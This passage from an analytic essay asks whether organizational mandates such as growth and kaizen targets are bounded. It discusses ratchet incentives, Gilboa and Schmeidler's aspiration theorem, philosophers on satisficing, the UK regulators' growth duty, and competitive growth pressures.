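If this year's success becomes next year's minimum, a company might, over several years, get as much out of its staff as a maximizer would. This ratchet is a problem for the claim that a goal is bounded as long as people can stop once they reach the target for the week or the year, as kaizen teams, startup founders and GE's managers could.

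### The ratchet rule

Let *T(t)* be the target for period *t* and *y(t)* the result. A simple ratchet sets the next target as

T(t+1) = T(t) + d + k × (y(t) − T(t))

Each period, the company raises the target by a planned amount, *d*, plus a share, *k*, of the team's surplus. If the team falls short, the surplus is negative, so that share lowers the target.

Suppose a sales team has a target of 100 machines a quarter, with *d* = 2 and *k* = 0.5, and sells 110 machines every quarter.

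| Quarter | Target | Sold | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 110 | 10 |
| 2 | 107 | 110 | 3 |
| 3 | 110.5 | 110 | −0.5 |
| 4 | 112.25 | 110 | −2.25 |
| Long run | 114 | 110 | −4 |

The target settles at a level where the team falls short by *d* ÷ *k* = 4, because the reduction for falling short then cancels the planned rise of two. The team beat its first target by 10%, but it misses every target from the third quarter on while still selling as many machines as before.

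To stay on target, the team has to sell two more machines each quarter than in the quarter before. After ten years it would need to sell 180 a quarter. The target has no upper limit, so a team whose improvements shrink, as the soldering team's did, will eventually fall behind.

But the rule limits the pace of growth. A team that could sell 150 machines this quarter can meet every target by selling 100 now, 102 next quarter and 104 the quarter after. If it sold 150 this quarter, its next target would be 127. A maximizer would want the 150 now, but the ratchet gives the team a reason not to reveal that it can sell them.

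### What an extra unit is worth

The American economist Martin Weitzman calculated in 1980 how strong that reason is. Suppose a factory manager earns a bonus of *b* for each unit above target and loses *b* for each unit below it. One extra unit this year earns the manager *b* but raises next year's target by *k*, which costs the manager *bk*. The target is still *k*(1 − *k*) higher the year after, then *k*(1 − *k*)² higher, and so on as the effect fades.

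At an interest rate of *r*, these future losses are worth

b × [k ÷ (1 + r) + k(1 − k) ÷ (1 + r)² + k(1 − k)² ÷ (1 + r)³ + …] = b × k ÷ (r + k)

in today's money. Subtracting them from *b* leaves

net value of an extra unit = b × r ÷ (r + k)

With *r* = 0.10 and *k* = 0.3, this is 0.10 ÷ 0.40, or a quarter of *b*. A manager who needs at least 40% of *b* to justify the effort of producing one more unit would produce it under a fixed target but not under this ratchet.

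If money earned no interest, the extra unit would be worth nothing to the manager. The increases in later targets, 0.3 + 0.21 + 0.147 and so on, add up to exactly one unit, so the manager eventually pays back the whole bonus and gains only by having the money earlier.

The first bit of ratcheting does the most damage. At 10% interest, the net value changes with *k* like this:

| Share of surplus added to the target, *k* | Net value of an extra unit |
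|---|---|
| 0 | 100% of *b* |
| 0.1 | 50% |
| 0.3 | 25% |
| 0.5 | 17% |
| 1 | 9% |

More frequent revisions also make the extra unit worth less to the manager. If the company applies *k* = 0.3 every month instead of every year, at the same yearly interest rate, the unit's value falls from 25% to less than 3% of *b*. The unit is worth more to a manager who may leave before the later targets apply. With yearly revisions and a 20% chance of leaving each year, its value rises from 25% to about 56% of *b*.

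In Weitzman's model, managers do less than they would if the target didn't depend on their results, though they may still beat it because they earn something by doing so. A company that seeks the maximum by raising its target after each success therefore gives its staff a reason to hide some of their ability.

### Soviet factories and an American tire plant

The best-known examples come from Soviet planning. Joseph Berliner, an American economist who drew heavily on interviews with émigrés, described the problem in 1957. According to Bhaskar's summary in *The Ratchet Effect Re-examined* (2014), a factory that met or exceeded its plan got a higher target in later years, which weakened the manager's incentive to work hard in the current year. Such accounts explain why managers held back, but we can't use them to estimate how much output the country lost.

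Workers in capitalist firms had learned the same lesson. In the early 1930s Stanley Mathewson, an American industrial sociologist, collected accounts from workers paid by the piece. When workers at one large tire plant raised their earnings to $12 a day, the company immediately cut the rate. From then on they took care not to earn more than $7. Bhaskar notes that workers in several such studies also punished colleagues who produced too much, since one fast worker could get everyone's rate cut.

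### Renting a food stand

Workers may limit their output for many reasons, including tiredness and dislike of the boss. In *Competition and the Ratchet Effect*, Charness, Kuhn and Villeval (2010) isolated the ratchet effect from these in a laboratory experiment with 159 students in France. Some students played firms that owned a food stand on campus, and others played talented workers who rented it. A computer played the less talented workers, who made up two-thirds of the workforce.

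In the first stage, the rent was low and a talented worker chose between high and low output. The firm saw the output but not whether the worker was talented. It then set a low or a high rent for the second stage, which lasted twice as long. If the firm raised the rent only after seeing high output, a talented worker earned these amounts:

| First-stage output | First stage | Second stage | Total |
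|---|---|---|---|
| High | 35 | 34 | 69 |
| Low | 22.5 | 70 | 92.5 |

When the students played only the first stage, talented workers chose high output 92.9% of the time. When a second stage followed, they chose it in the first stage only 37.9% of the time, but in the second stage, which was the last, they chose it 94.6% of the time. Holding back in the first stage made sense, because firms charged the high rent after 92.5% of high outputs and only 11.9% of low ones.

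Only 14 students played talented workers in this version, and four of them always chose high output, apparently without seeing the trap. Still, it is hard to think of another reason why the same people would hold back in the first stage but not in the second.

The effect nearly disappeared with competition. When two firms competed for each worker, talented workers always chose high output, since a firm that raised the rent would probably lose them to the other. When two workers competed for each firm, talented workers chose high output 88.4% of the time. Firms in that version usually did raise the rent on workers who had shown their talent. But a worker who hid it might not get the stand again anyway, and so had little to gain by hiding it, much like a manager who expects to leave.

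### Setting targets at 376 travel agencies

Laboratory experiments can show that people respond to a ratchet, but not whether companies use one. In *Ratcheting Effect and the Role of Relative Target Setting*, Aranda, Arellano and Davila (2013) studied a large European travel company that set yearly sales targets for each branch. Their data covered 376 branches from 2002 to 2006, a total of 1,105 branch-years. Each branch manager negotiated the target with a regional director, with no set formula. The director proposed a target and sometimes revised it to fit the division's financial goals.

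The directors nevertheless set targets much as if they had a formula. For each 1% by which a branch beat its target, its next target went up by a further 0.96%, but for each 1% by which it fell short, the next target went down by only 0.33%.

This asymmetry pushes targets upwards even when results don't improve. For example, if a branch with a target of 100 sells 110, its next target is 109.6, leaving aside general growth. If it then misses that target by 10%, the target falls by 3.3%, to about 106, which is 6% higher than the original.

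The directors also compared branches with their neighbors. When Aranda and colleagues took this into account, the two figures became 0.73% and 0.35%. A branch whose target was already 10% above what nearby branches had sold per employee got an increase about five percentage points smaller. If such a branch beat its target, the directors added less of the surplus to its next target, perhaps because they attributed it to luck or unsustainable effort.

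Comparing branches could reduce the incentive to hold back, because one branch's extra sales hardly change its neighbors' average. In Weitzman's formula, this means a smaller *k*. IESE's *The Tao of target setting* (2015), an article from one researcher's business school, recommends the practice for this reason. The recommendation is sensible, but the study measured how directors set targets and didn't test whether branch staff held back. The practice could fail if branches agree to go slowly, as factory workers often did.

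### A brake on sales in Chile

Better evidence on lost output comes from CCU, Chile's largest drinks producer and distributor. In *Measuring the Output Reduction due to Incentive Ratcheting in the Field*, Bojilov, Brahm and Poblete (2025) studied the company's sales force of just over 600 people. About half of a salesperson's pay depended on sales relative to monthly goals.

Until August 2016, supervisors in the big cities set these goals as they saw fit. Some raised them sharply after a good month and others hardly did. CCU then moved everyone to a formula that it already used elsewhere:

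goal = 25% of last month's sales + 15% of the month before's + 10% of the month before that's + 50% of the same month's last year

This is also a ratchet. If a salesperson sells an extra 100 cases in March, the goal goes up by 25 cases in April, 15 in May, 10 in June and 50 the following March. As in Weitzman's rule, the increases add up to the full 100.

The change was useful to the researchers because it reduced ratcheting for salespeople with strict supervisors and increased it for those with lenient ones. The new system was also part of the salespeople's contracts, so they had reason to believe it would last. Bojilov and colleagues compared how each group's sales changed and found that reducing a supervisor's ratcheting by one standard deviation raised sales by 19% on average.

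Going from no ratcheting to some had about twice the effect of going from an average amount to a lot, which fits the steep start of Weitzman's curve. The researchers estimate that removing ratcheting would raise sales by 34–39%. They treat this as an upper limit because achieving it would require CCU to convince its staff that it would never again use past sales to set a goal.

The daily figures also show that salespeople slowed down as they neared and passed the goal. From 2017 to 2019, under the formula, a salesperson who had reached 80–90% of the month's goal sold 8% less per day than one who was further behind. Daily sales were 18% lower just past the goal and 27% lower beyond 120% of it. Some of this may be because people felt they had done enough, or because commissions stopped rising at 125% of the goal, but neither explains why they slowed down before reaching it. In a 2017 union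 document, one salesperson said, "I just meet the goals," and staff complained that the system held back sales.

The size of the effect may be unusual. CCU dominates its industry in Chile, so its salespeople have few similar employers to go to, and the French experiment suggests that ratchets do the most harm when workers have few alternatives. But tree planters also held back in a field experiment that Bojilov and colleagues describe, working about 20% less hard when their employer told them that their pay rate would depend on how the first few days went.

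### When a higher target is easier to reach

Raising a target after a success doesn't always leave the manager worse off. Suppose a manager finds a better way to sell and can now sell 115 machines a quarter instead of 100. If the target rises from 100 to 107, it's still easier to reach than before.

Matějka, Mahlendorf and Schäffer (2024) argue in *The Ratchet Effect* that earlier researchers overlooked this. Many had checked whether targets rose after good results and treated the rise as a sign of weaker incentives. Such tests often find a ratchet effect where none exists, according to the abstract of a talk Matějka gave at LMU Munich School of Management (*Accounting Research Workshop (ARW)*, 2021). Another common test is whether people who beat one target tend to beat the next. It works better but can still be inconclusive.

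The three researchers therefore used annual surveys from 2011 to 2019 to see how difficult managers thought their targets were. As in earlier studies, targets rose after good performance, but managers who had done well found their next targets easier. The researchers therefore rejected the idea that success had been bad for these managers. The pattern was stronger where successful managers knew more than their bosses about future results, and where long-term promises were more believable.

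This weakens the case that the travel company's staff had reason to hold back, since that study looked only at the targets. It weakens the results from Chile and France much less, because the researchers there measured output. The surveys covered senior managers and executives, who can bargain over their targets, unlike a salesperson whose target comes from a formula. The conclusion also depends on the researchers' model of how targets affect effort. A manager whose business has improved may find next year's target easy and still know that it would have been easier after a worse year.

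Other research suggests that companies treat their best managers gently. In LSE Business Review, accounting professor Wim Van der Stede describes a survey of how 666 organizations set earnings targets. Managers with a good record often got a lower target after a miss, and their companies were slow to raise it after a success. Managers with a weaker record had their targets raised after a success but rarely lowered after a miss. Trust seems to matter as well. Strategic Finance's *Reversing the Ratchet Effect* reports a study by Jasmijn Bol and Jeremy Lill in which bosses who had a trusting relationship with an employee didn't raise targets unfairly, and the employee kept working after reaching them.

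In these companies, the principal could take more of the surplus next year but chooses not to. This is hard to reconcile with maximizing a little at a time, unless leaving some of the surplus is the best way to get more later.

### Aspiration levels that move by themselves

People and companies also raise the targets they set for themselves. Richard Cyert and James March, who studied how firms make decisions, argued in *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963) that a company's goal depends on its previous goal, its own recent results and the results of comparable companies. In their account, the goal rises after success and falls after failure.

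For example, a company might give its last goal a weight of 50%, its last result 30% and its rivals' average result 20%. If those figures were 100, 110 and 120, the new goal would be 50 + 33 + 24 = 107. The travel company's directors used much the same inputs. The students in the airline simulation may have done something similar when they gave up on the board's profit target.

If we leave out the rivals and the planned rise, the ratchet rule becomes

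T(t+1) = (1 − k) × T(t) + k × y(t)

which is a weighted average of the old target and the latest result. The arithmetic is the same whether a boss applies it or people apply it to themselves. But people who set their own standard have nobody to hide their ability from, so the main thing that held the sales team back is gone. They might then improve until they reach the best result they could possibly get.

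### Gilboa and Schmeidler's theorem

Gilboa and Schmeidler (1996) proved in *Case-Based Optimization* that, under certain conditions, an agent that satisfices in Simon's sense ends up choosing the best option almost all the time.

The agent chooses again and again from a fixed list of options. Each has a payoff that varies by chance around an average, and the agent doesn't know the averages. It gives each option a score by adding up, over all the times it has used that option,

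payoff − A

where *A* is its current aspiration level. An option it has never tried scores zero. The agent always picks the option with the highest score, so as long as something it has tried scores above zero, it won't try anything new.

*Realistic* adjustment means that the aspiration level keeps moving towards the best average payoff the agent has found so far, which we can call *M*:

A(t) = α × A(t−1) + (1 − α) × M(t)

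where α is a fixed number between 0 and 1. This is the ratchet rule with no planned rise, with 1 − α in place of *k*, and with the best average in place of the latest result.

*Ambitious* adjustment can take two forms, and each gives a theorem:

- If the agent starts with a high enough aspiration level, the share of its choices that go to the best option approaches 100%, with a probability as close to 1 as we like. How high is high enough depends on the payoffs, which the agent doesn't know.
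- If the agent now and then sets its level a fixed amount above *M*, the same thing happens with probability 1, whatever level it started from. It must never stop doing this, but it must do it more and more rarely, so that the share of such periods shrinks to zero.

An agent could meet the last requirement by raising its level in periods 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on. It would then do so 100 times in the first 10,000 periods (1%) and 1,000 times in the first million (0.1%).

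### Three places to park a food truck

Suppose a food truck owner can park in one of three squares. Daily takings are $600 in the first, $800 in the second and $1,000 in the third, but she doesn't know this. She would be happy with $500 a day and happens to start in the first.

She takes $600 and is satisfied. Her aspiration level gradually rises towards $600 but never passes it, so she stays there for good. An agent that is realistic but not ambitious settles on the first acceptable option it finds, which may be far from the best.

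Now suppose that after nine days she wonders whether she could do better, and raises her level to $700. The first square's score is now 9 × (600 − 700) = −900. The squares she hasn't tried score zero, so she moves to one of them, say the second. It brings in $800, and she is satisfied again. When she later raises her level to $900, she tries the third square and finds the $1,000.

She'll still sometimes raise her level, and may then go back to a worse square for a few days. But her level soon drifts back towards $1,000, and these episodes become rarer. In the long run she spends almost every day in the third square, although on most days she only looks for takings that are good enough.

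The agent adds up its results instead of averaging them because real takings vary. An owner who compared averages might never return to a good square where it had rained on her first two days. With a running total, if her level is above the average takings of a square she uses often, that square looks worse over time, and she eventually tries the rainy one again.

### Where organizations fall short

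Few organizations meet the theorem's conditions. The requirement that ambition be rare is the easiest to break. The sales team's company adds two machines to the target every quarter, which always keeps it above anything the team has achieved. Suppose the team has one sales method that brings in 110 machines and another that brings in 105, and scores them as Gilboa and Schmeidler's agent would. With the level stuck at 114, the methods fall short by 4 and 9. The agent uses each option in inverse proportion to its shortfall. Because neither method ever reaches the level, the team would keep switching between them forever and use the better one only 9 ÷ 13, or 69%, of the time.

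A target that never comes down causes the same problem on a larger scale. If a board insists on $820 million when the best strategy earns $400 million and the worst $300 million, it will see the two strategies as almost equally bad. Gilboa and Schmeidler note that an agent that is ambitious but not realistic chooses nearly at random. The travel company's directors were more realistic, but they raised targets much more readily than they lowered them.

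Other organizations lack ambition. A director may have no time to look for improvements, as at the Indian textile plants, or a hospital that has just met its target may see no reason to go further. In the words of the paper, "it is more important not to lose hope than to have great expectations." The theorem requires people to keep asking whether they could do better, even after a long run of success.

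The average payoff of each option must also stay the same, but Analog Devices' rivals were improving too, and a square that was best last summer may be empty after an office closes. One choice also can't affect the payoff of the next. This condition fails for a salesperson under a ratchet, because a good month makes the following month pay less.

The agent also tries every option, including the worst, and can keep going after any number of failures. A startup with six months of cash can't do this, and neither can an aircraft maker.

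Finally, the list of options has to be finite. An agent with an endless list and a high aspiration level would keep trying new things and never settle. The paper suggests that a similar result would hold when options resemble one another, so that a seller who has tried a price of $20 has a fair idea of what would happen at $20.01. The condition is harder to apply to kaizen teams, since they keep inventing options that weren't on the list.

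### Are limits within each period enough?

The theorem shows that an agent can be satisfied with good enough on almost every day of its life and still end up making the same choices as a maximizer. This refutes the simplest version of the claim that such targets are bounded. A team that stops searching when it hits its number on Wednesday may still have an unbounded goal over ten years.

But the option the agent settles on depends on what counts as a payoff and which options are available. Suppose the clinic manager tries one booking system after another and counts only the days taken off the wait. If one of the systems abolishes follow-up appointments, a patient and realistic manager will eventually settle on it. If the payoff also includes patients' health and staff costs, the same process leads to the system best for the clinic as a whole. If the board has ruled out unsafe systems, the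 manager will never try one, however long the search lasts.

In a long series of targets, a limit on the level to be reached is the weakest kind, because each success can move it. Limits on how the target may be pursued stay in force, provided that the principal doesn't loosen them when raising the target. Competing aims also continue to act as limits, as long as they count towards the result in every period.

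The best option on the list may still leave people with time to spare. The owner of the food truck ends up in the best square, but she doesn't have to work until midnight unless longer hours are among her options and she values the extra money more than the sleep. She may also take a very long time to get there. The theorem describes what happens in the limit and gives no bound on how long that takes, while a company that reconsiders its methods every quarter makes only 40 such choices in ten years.

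## The larger plan that a mandate serves

The food truck owner goes home in the evening because she wants sleep as well as money. People who think mandates are bounded make a similar point about kaizen and growth. They argue that nobody improves a process or expands a company for its own sake, and that the reason for doing it also determines how much is worth doing.

The argument has three steps:

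1. People adopt a mandate as a means to something else in a larger plan.
2. They want a means only as far as its end requires.
3. The plan also holds other aims and norms, which compete for the same money, time and attention.

If all of this is true, a mandate has a limit in any given week, quarter or year, even when its wording sets none. A carmaker improves its assembly line to sell good cars at a profit, so it has no use for a car that nobody ordered, and it needs some of its engineers to design next year's model.

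### Aristotle on stores and coins

The oldest version of the argument is in Aristotle's *Politics*, from around 350 BC. Aristotle asks whether getting wealth is part of managing a household, and answers that it depends on the kind of wealth. A household needs food, tools and other things it will use. He defines riches of this kind as a set of instruments, and no craft needs an unlimited number of them. A weaver who works alone may want a second loom, but has no use for 50.

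A shoemaker who swaps shoes for grain stops when he has enough grain. But once coins exist, a merchant can trade just to get more coins, and no number of coins completes that task. Aristotle thought people confused the two because both use the same property. Some people, he wrote, were intent on living but not on living well, and came to believe that the whole point of running a household was to increase their money without limit.

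His general rule is that every craft pursues its end "to the uttermost", while the end limits the means. Doctors want their patients to be as healthy as possible, but a patient who needs two pills a day won't be healthier on 20. This rule is the best short defense of the second step, but it also means that growth has no limit if someone treats it as the end. Bosworth did this in his memo when he treated connecting people as good in itself.

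Aristotle also tells of the philosopher Thales, who knew what his money was for. People mocked him for being poor. One winter he foresaw a large olive harvest and put down deposits on all the olive presses in Miletus and Chios while nobody else wanted them. At harvest time he rented them out at whatever price he liked. Nothing in the olive trade would have stopped him from doing the same every year, but in Aristotle's account he did it to show that philosophers could easily get rich and had other ambitions.

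Thakkar (2025), in *Aristotle on Moneymaking*, argues that Aristotle failed to apply this critique in the rest of his social and political theory, even in several places where he should have. Readers have to work out what the critique implies for an organization, where the people who get the wealth are often not the people who use it.

### Plans that rule options out

The American philosopher Michael Bratman explains in more detail how a plan limits what people do from day to day. *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (Bratman, 1987) treats intentions as parts of plans that people leave incomplete and fill in later. Suppose the clinic manager decides in June to run a vaccination campaign in October. The manager then has to find nurses to give the injections, and can't also put those nurses on extra Saturday sessions to cut the waiting list. In *Rational Planning Agency*, Bratman likewise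 describes a partial plan as raising questions about means and filtering the possible answers.

The filter saves people from weighing everything again. The manager doesn't compare vaccinations with waiting times every Monday in October, because the Saturday sessions are no longer on the list. Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988) built this idea into a design for a reasoning program with limited time and computing power, in which plans reduce how much further reasoning the program has to do. An especially important option can still get past the filter and reopen the plan, as might happen at the clinic during a measles outbreak.

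This supports the third step, since people usually have a fairly full plan when they receive a new mandate. But the filter removes only options that conflict with the rest of the plan. If the manager finds a way to shorten the wait without such a conflict, the filter allows it, however short the wait already is. People can also change their plans to favor the mandate. Toyota's president described something like this when he told Congress that the company's order of priorities had become confused before the recalls.

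### Enough of one thing for the sake of the rest

*Rationality within Reason* (Schmidtz, 1992) explains why someone who wants their whole life to go well shouldn't try to make every part of it go as well as possible. The parts compete, so someone who insists on finding the best possible house will have less time for their job, their children and everything else they wanted a house for.

A house hunter can limit the search by looking for a month and taking the best house seen, or by taking the first house that is good enough. Schmidtz mentions a friend who listed the features he wanted and decided to buy the first house that had at least 85% of them. The first house he looked at scored 85%, so he bought it.

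Schmidtz recommends using both the time limit and the standard. Without the standard, a person who found a good house on the second day would keep looking for the rest of the month, and without the time limit, a person might search for years.

Businesses also use both kinds of limit. Graham's weekly growth rate limits the result. Danaher limited the time by having its company heads spend three days on a factory floor every six weeks, looking for as much waste as they could find. They were constrained maximizers for those three days, but their search was bounded across the six weeks because they had other work to return to.

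Schmidtz also gives a reason to stop improving for a while. Someone who moves to a better house every month has all the expense and trouble of moving but never gets to enjoy a house. Suppose a new assembly method takes 40 hours to introduce and saves one hour a day. A team that replaces it after 30 days has lost ten hours. Toyota's teams in Kentucky kept a new standard for two or three months before changing it again, which gave them time to make up the hours spent introducing it.

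He borrows a stranger example from the philosopher John Pollock. An immortal person owns a bottle of EverBetter Wine, which improves so quickly that waiting one more day is always worth it. Someone who waits each day for this reason never drinks the wine. The sensible plan is to pick a date, such as New Year's Eve, and drink it then, even though it would be better the day after.

Many mandates have this structure. A software team can nearly always improve its product by working on it for another week, but if it delays the release every week for that reason, customers never get the product. The team is right to choose a release date even though it can't show that the date is the best one, because a limit can be arbitrary and still be reasonable. For the same reason, founders don't have to prove that 7% is a better weekly target than 7.1%.

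But the people in Schmidtz's account settle for enough in one area so that they can do as well as possible overall. He thinks satisficing has to be justified by some broader goal, while making one's life as a whole go well needs no such justification. This resembles the theorem on moving aspirations, in which an agent that is usually content still ends up with the best option.

Schmidtz doesn't think a best overall plan always exists. A person who must choose between their family and a cause they believe in may have no common scale for comparing the two. This qualification applies less to companies, because investors can put a price on most of what a company does. A company's larger plan may well be something to maximize.

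### A growth mandate with its limits in writing

Most principals leave the larger plan unstated, but the British government has written much of it down for its regulators. Under section 108 of the *Deregulation Act 2015*, anyone who exercises certain regulatory functions must "have regard to the desirability of promoting economic growth". In particular, they must consider the importance of acting only when needed and proportionately. This growth duty has no numerical target or end date.

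The duty took effect in March 2017 and applies to most national regulators. According to the Department for Business and Trade's *Growth duty*, it has also covered the regulators of communications, energy and water since May 2024. Regulators must consider the guidance in the UK government's *Growth Duty* (2024), which dates from the same month and was still current in August 2026.

In that guidance, the government rules out pursuing growth at the expense of necessary protections or using the growth duty as an excuse to neglect other duties. A regulator may consider growth and decide that something else takes precedence. Growth here means medium- to long-term growth across the whole British economy, so a regulator can't meet the duty just by helping the companies it oversees make more money this year.

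Suppose a factory's application for a pollution permit takes 40 weeks, and 15 of those weeks are spent on forms that duplicate information. Dropping the duplicate forms would help the factory without harming the river. Skipping the water tests would save another five weeks but remove a necessary protection. The government leaves the regulator to judge the harder choices in between, such as whether to move staff from inspections to applications.

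The growth duty is a clear case of a principal that wants more growth indefinitely but wouldn't sacrifice everything else for it. It is weaker evidence about startups, because regulators only have to take growth into account, while founders are supposed to produce it.

Competing aims can also leave a mandate with little force. In January 2026, nearly nine years after the growth duty took effect, 71% of the regulators surveyed for the National Audit Office's *Regulating for growth* (2026) reported implementing it. Parliament also required regulators to report on the duty's effects, but the government never brought that requirement into force. *The Regulating For Growth Bill* (Carr, 2026) mentions that an attempt to count the duties of Natural England, the government's nature adviser, was abandoned at 400. An official with that many duties can easily consider growth and then do nothing differently.

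The UK government plans to strengthen the duty. *The King's Speech 2026 background briefing notes* (2026) describes a bill that would give leading regulators a clear mandate to "prioritise growth" without undermining their core functions. Ministers would also be able to tell each regulator what growth means in its field. According to the government's *Regulation action plan progress report* (2026), published in July, these tailored instructions are to replace the one-size-fits-all guidance.

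The briefing notes also require regulators to keep prioritizing their core duties. A regulator can't put both growth and those duties first when they conflict, so someone will still have to decide how much risk to a river is acceptable for a given amount of growth.

### Ends without a limit

The growth duty has other duties above or beside it, but some mandates serve a purpose that is itself open-ended. The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes thought most of human life was like this. In *Leviathan* (1651), he rejected the older philosophers' idea of a final good in which desire comes to rest, and described a general human inclination to "a perpetual and restless desire of power after power", which ends only in death.

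Hobbes allowed that people might be content with moderate power, but he thought they keep seeking more because they can't be sure of keeping what they have without it. For example, the people of a town may feel safe only if they have more soldiers than the neighboring town. If their neighbors feel the same way, each town has a reason to add soldiers whenever the other does.

Each town still seeks power only as a means, and only as much as its safety requires. But that amount rises every time the neighbor recruits, so the second step of the argument can be true without setting a fixed limit. Hobbes's solution was a ruler strong enough to keep the peace, so that people could live safely with moderate power.

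In *Value Maximization, Stakeholder Theory, and the Corporate Objective Function* (2001), the American economist Michael Jensen argued that managers need a single objective. He deliberately chose an open-ended one, which was to maximize the company's total long-run market value, including both debt and shares. He reasoned that if a board tells managers to serve customers, employees, suppliers and investors without saying how to trade one group off against another, the managers can't make consistent choices and nobody can hold them to account.

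Growth would still have a limit under this rule. Suppose a company can buy advertising in blocks of $1 million. The first block would add $3 million to the company's value before subtracting its cost, the second $1.5 million and the third $800,000. A company that follows Jensen would buy only the first two blocks, even though the third would bring in more customers. It would also stop halving its defects once another halving cost more than it was worth.

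Jensen therefore supports the claim that growth is a means with limits, but denies that the plan it serves has limits. He also accepts that maximizing company value is good for society only if companies don't have monopolies or impose costs on outsiders, and he leaves those problems to governments.

Value is also a means for each shareholder, who wants money for a house or for old age. But a pension fund keeps gaining new members, so there is never a year when all its savers have enough. A company's managers can therefore face a demand for more value every year, even if a fixed sum would satisfy each person behind that demand.

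Under the Companies Act 2006, British directors must promote the company's success for the benefit of its shareholders and, in doing so, have regard to employees, suppliers, the community and the environment. The company's success is the main aim and protecting other people is one of the things to consider, whereas for a regulator, growth is one of the things to consider. People sometimes describe directors' duties as stricter than this and closer to Jensen's view. In a House of Commons debate recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Company Directors (Duties) Bill* (2025), the Liberal Democrat MP Martin Wrigley says that directors have one overriding duty, to maximize shareholders' interests.

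### When rivals set the pace

Karl Marx described a pressure on businesses similar to the one on Hobbes's towns. He argued that competition forces capitalists to keep expanding their capital just to preserve it. Economists who study *growth imperatives* ask whether he was right, and whether companies have any real choice about growing.

Myron Gordon and Jeffrey Rosenthal (2003) argued that profits are so uncertain that a company that doesn't grow runs a high risk of eventually going bankrupt. Oliver Richters and Andreas Siemoneit (2019) reviewed several proposed causes of the pressure to grow and judged technology the most important. When one company installs a cheaper machine, its rivals have to invest too or lose their customers.

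Suppose a company makes a product for $90 and sells it for $100. Its rivals cut their costs by 3% a year and lower their prices by the same percentage. If the company matches their prices without cutting its own costs, its price after *t* years is 100 × 0.97ᵗ, which falls below its $90 cost after about three and a half years. To keep its profit margin, it has to cut its costs by 3% a year, but not by 10%, even if it could. Its rivals' cuts set its aspiration level, which moves every year, but the company can still reach it and stop for the year.

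A race for a single prize is harder to stop. The economist Gordon Tullock studied contests in which each side's chance of winning equals its share of the total spending. Suppose two startups compete for a market worth $100 million. If they spend *s*₁ and *s*₂, the first expects to make

100 × s₁ ÷ (s₁ + s₂) − s₁

in millions of dollars. They might agree to spend $1 million each, and then each could expect to make $49 million. But if one keeps to the agreement, the other does best by spending $9 million. That gives it a 90% chance of winning and an expected profit of $81 million. The agreement is unlikely to last. Neither startup can gain by changing its spending only when both spend $25 million, and each then expects to make just $25 million.

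Even this race has a limit, because spending another dollar beyond $25 million would add less than a dollar to either side's expected winnings. But both founders would prefer a much lower limit, and neither can choose it alone. Each might truthfully tell an interviewer that they can't risk slowing down.

The case against a general growth imperative is also fairly strong. Some of the debate is about whole economies. Mathias Binswanger (2009) argued that companies taken together can't keep making profits without growth. Tim Jackson and Peter Victor (2015) modeled an economy with banks and interest-bearing debt, and found that neither credit nor interest alone forced it to grow. Neither result shows whether a single company must grow, because a company can stay the same size while the economy around it grows.

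Erik Hurst and Benjamin Pugsley (2011) found that most small-business owners in the United States had little desire to grow large. Many had started their businesses for other reasons, such as being their own boss. They often worked in fields like plumbing and law, which have many competitors and where a single firm can't easily serve a whole city.

The pressure to grow depends on the market and partly on earlier choices. A founder who takes venture capital accepts a plan that relies on a few huge successes. If the founder later has no choice about growing, that is partly a result of the earlier decision to accept this plan.

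Competition determines how much a company must improve to survive, whereas the embedding-plan argument concerns the most improvement its owners want. In an ordinary market, that upper limit is well above what survival requires. In a very close race, a company may have to do nearly everything it can just to survive, and an observer could then no longer tell whether its goal was bounded or maximizing.

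### One more unit, free of charge

Rules and budgets may limit how someone pursues a goal without limiting how much they want to achieve. A salesperson might work 40 hours a week and never lie to a customer, but still want every sale those limits allow.

One way to separate the two is to imagine offering the holder of a goal a little more at different prices. Suppose the clinic's wait is down to 14 days, as the board wanted, and the manager has $20,000 to spare. A retired doctor offers to see enough patients to take one more day off the wait. The first offer is free, and later ones cost more. Four kinds of manager would respond like this:

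| Price of one more day off the wait | Wants no more | Weighs the cost | Constrained maximizer | Literal maximizer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Declines | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |
| $5,000 | Declines | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |
| $20,000, the whole spare budget | Declines | Declines | Accepts | Accepts |
| An end to follow-up appointments | Declines | Declines | Declines | Accepts |

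Most sensible managers would accept the free day and refuse at some price well before the last row. Their effort is limited, but they would still prefer a shorter wait.

The free offer has to be completely free, which is rare. Metapsychology's *Satisficing and Maximizing* gives the example of Kate, who turns down a friend's chocolates after a good meal because she has had enough. She may not want any more pleasure from food, or she may be thinking of something else, such as the work she has to get back to. Similarly, Toyota's refusal to build a 451st car doesn't show that it would turn down another sale, because an unsold car is a burden.

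Philosophers disagree about whether it can be rational to turn down a better option that has no downside. Michael Slote thinks it can, and gives the example of a home seller who accepts a good offer at once, even though waiting a few days for a higher one would carry no cost or risk. Schmidtz replies with the example of a seller who receives offers of $200,000 and $210,000 at the same moment and prefers the larger one. Both offers are good enough, so being good enough can't be a reason to take the smaller one.

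*We Are Optimizers* distinguishes people who stop at "good enough" to save time for something else from those who would stop even if they had no other use for the time. It finds the usual arguments for the second kind of stopping unconvincing. Schmidtz's example makes that view hard to reject, at least when the extra unit brings no burden.

If so, accepting a free unit doesn't make kaizen or growth exceptional, because the clinic manager and the couple saving for a house would accept one too. If a goal were unlimited whenever its holder would accept a free unit, nearly every goal would be unlimited, including the ones that everybody reads as bounded.

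The bounded reading still holds because it was always partly about cost, and a manager who accepts the free day but refuses the $20,000 one is keeping the cost in proportion. But anyone who defends that reading has to concede that "enough" isn't a fixed amount for this manager. It is the point at which more isn't worth the price, so it changes with the price.

Suppose the *y*th day off the clinic's original 21-day wait is worth 21,000 − 1,000*y* dollars to the board, and costs *c* × *y* dollars. The board should want the manager to stop where the two are equal, at

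y = 21,000 ÷ (1,000 + c)

| Cost factor, *c* | Days off the wait | Remaining wait |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 7 | 14 days |
| 500 | 14 | 7 days |
| 50 | 20 | 1 day |
| 0 | 21 | None |

The board values each day as much in the last row as in the first. At the highest cost, it seems satisfied with a two-week wait, but at a fortieth of that cost, it wants almost no wait. If cost is the only limit on a mandate, the mandate will therefore expand as the work gets cheaper, unless someone also sets a fixed level.

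How far a mandate goes also depends on whose burdens its holder counts. A holder that counts only its own still has a limit, but that limit can be much further out than anyone else would accept. A company can send another million marketing emails for very little money, so a growth team that counts only its own expenses has little reason to stop. The people who have to delete the emails might want it to stop much sooner.

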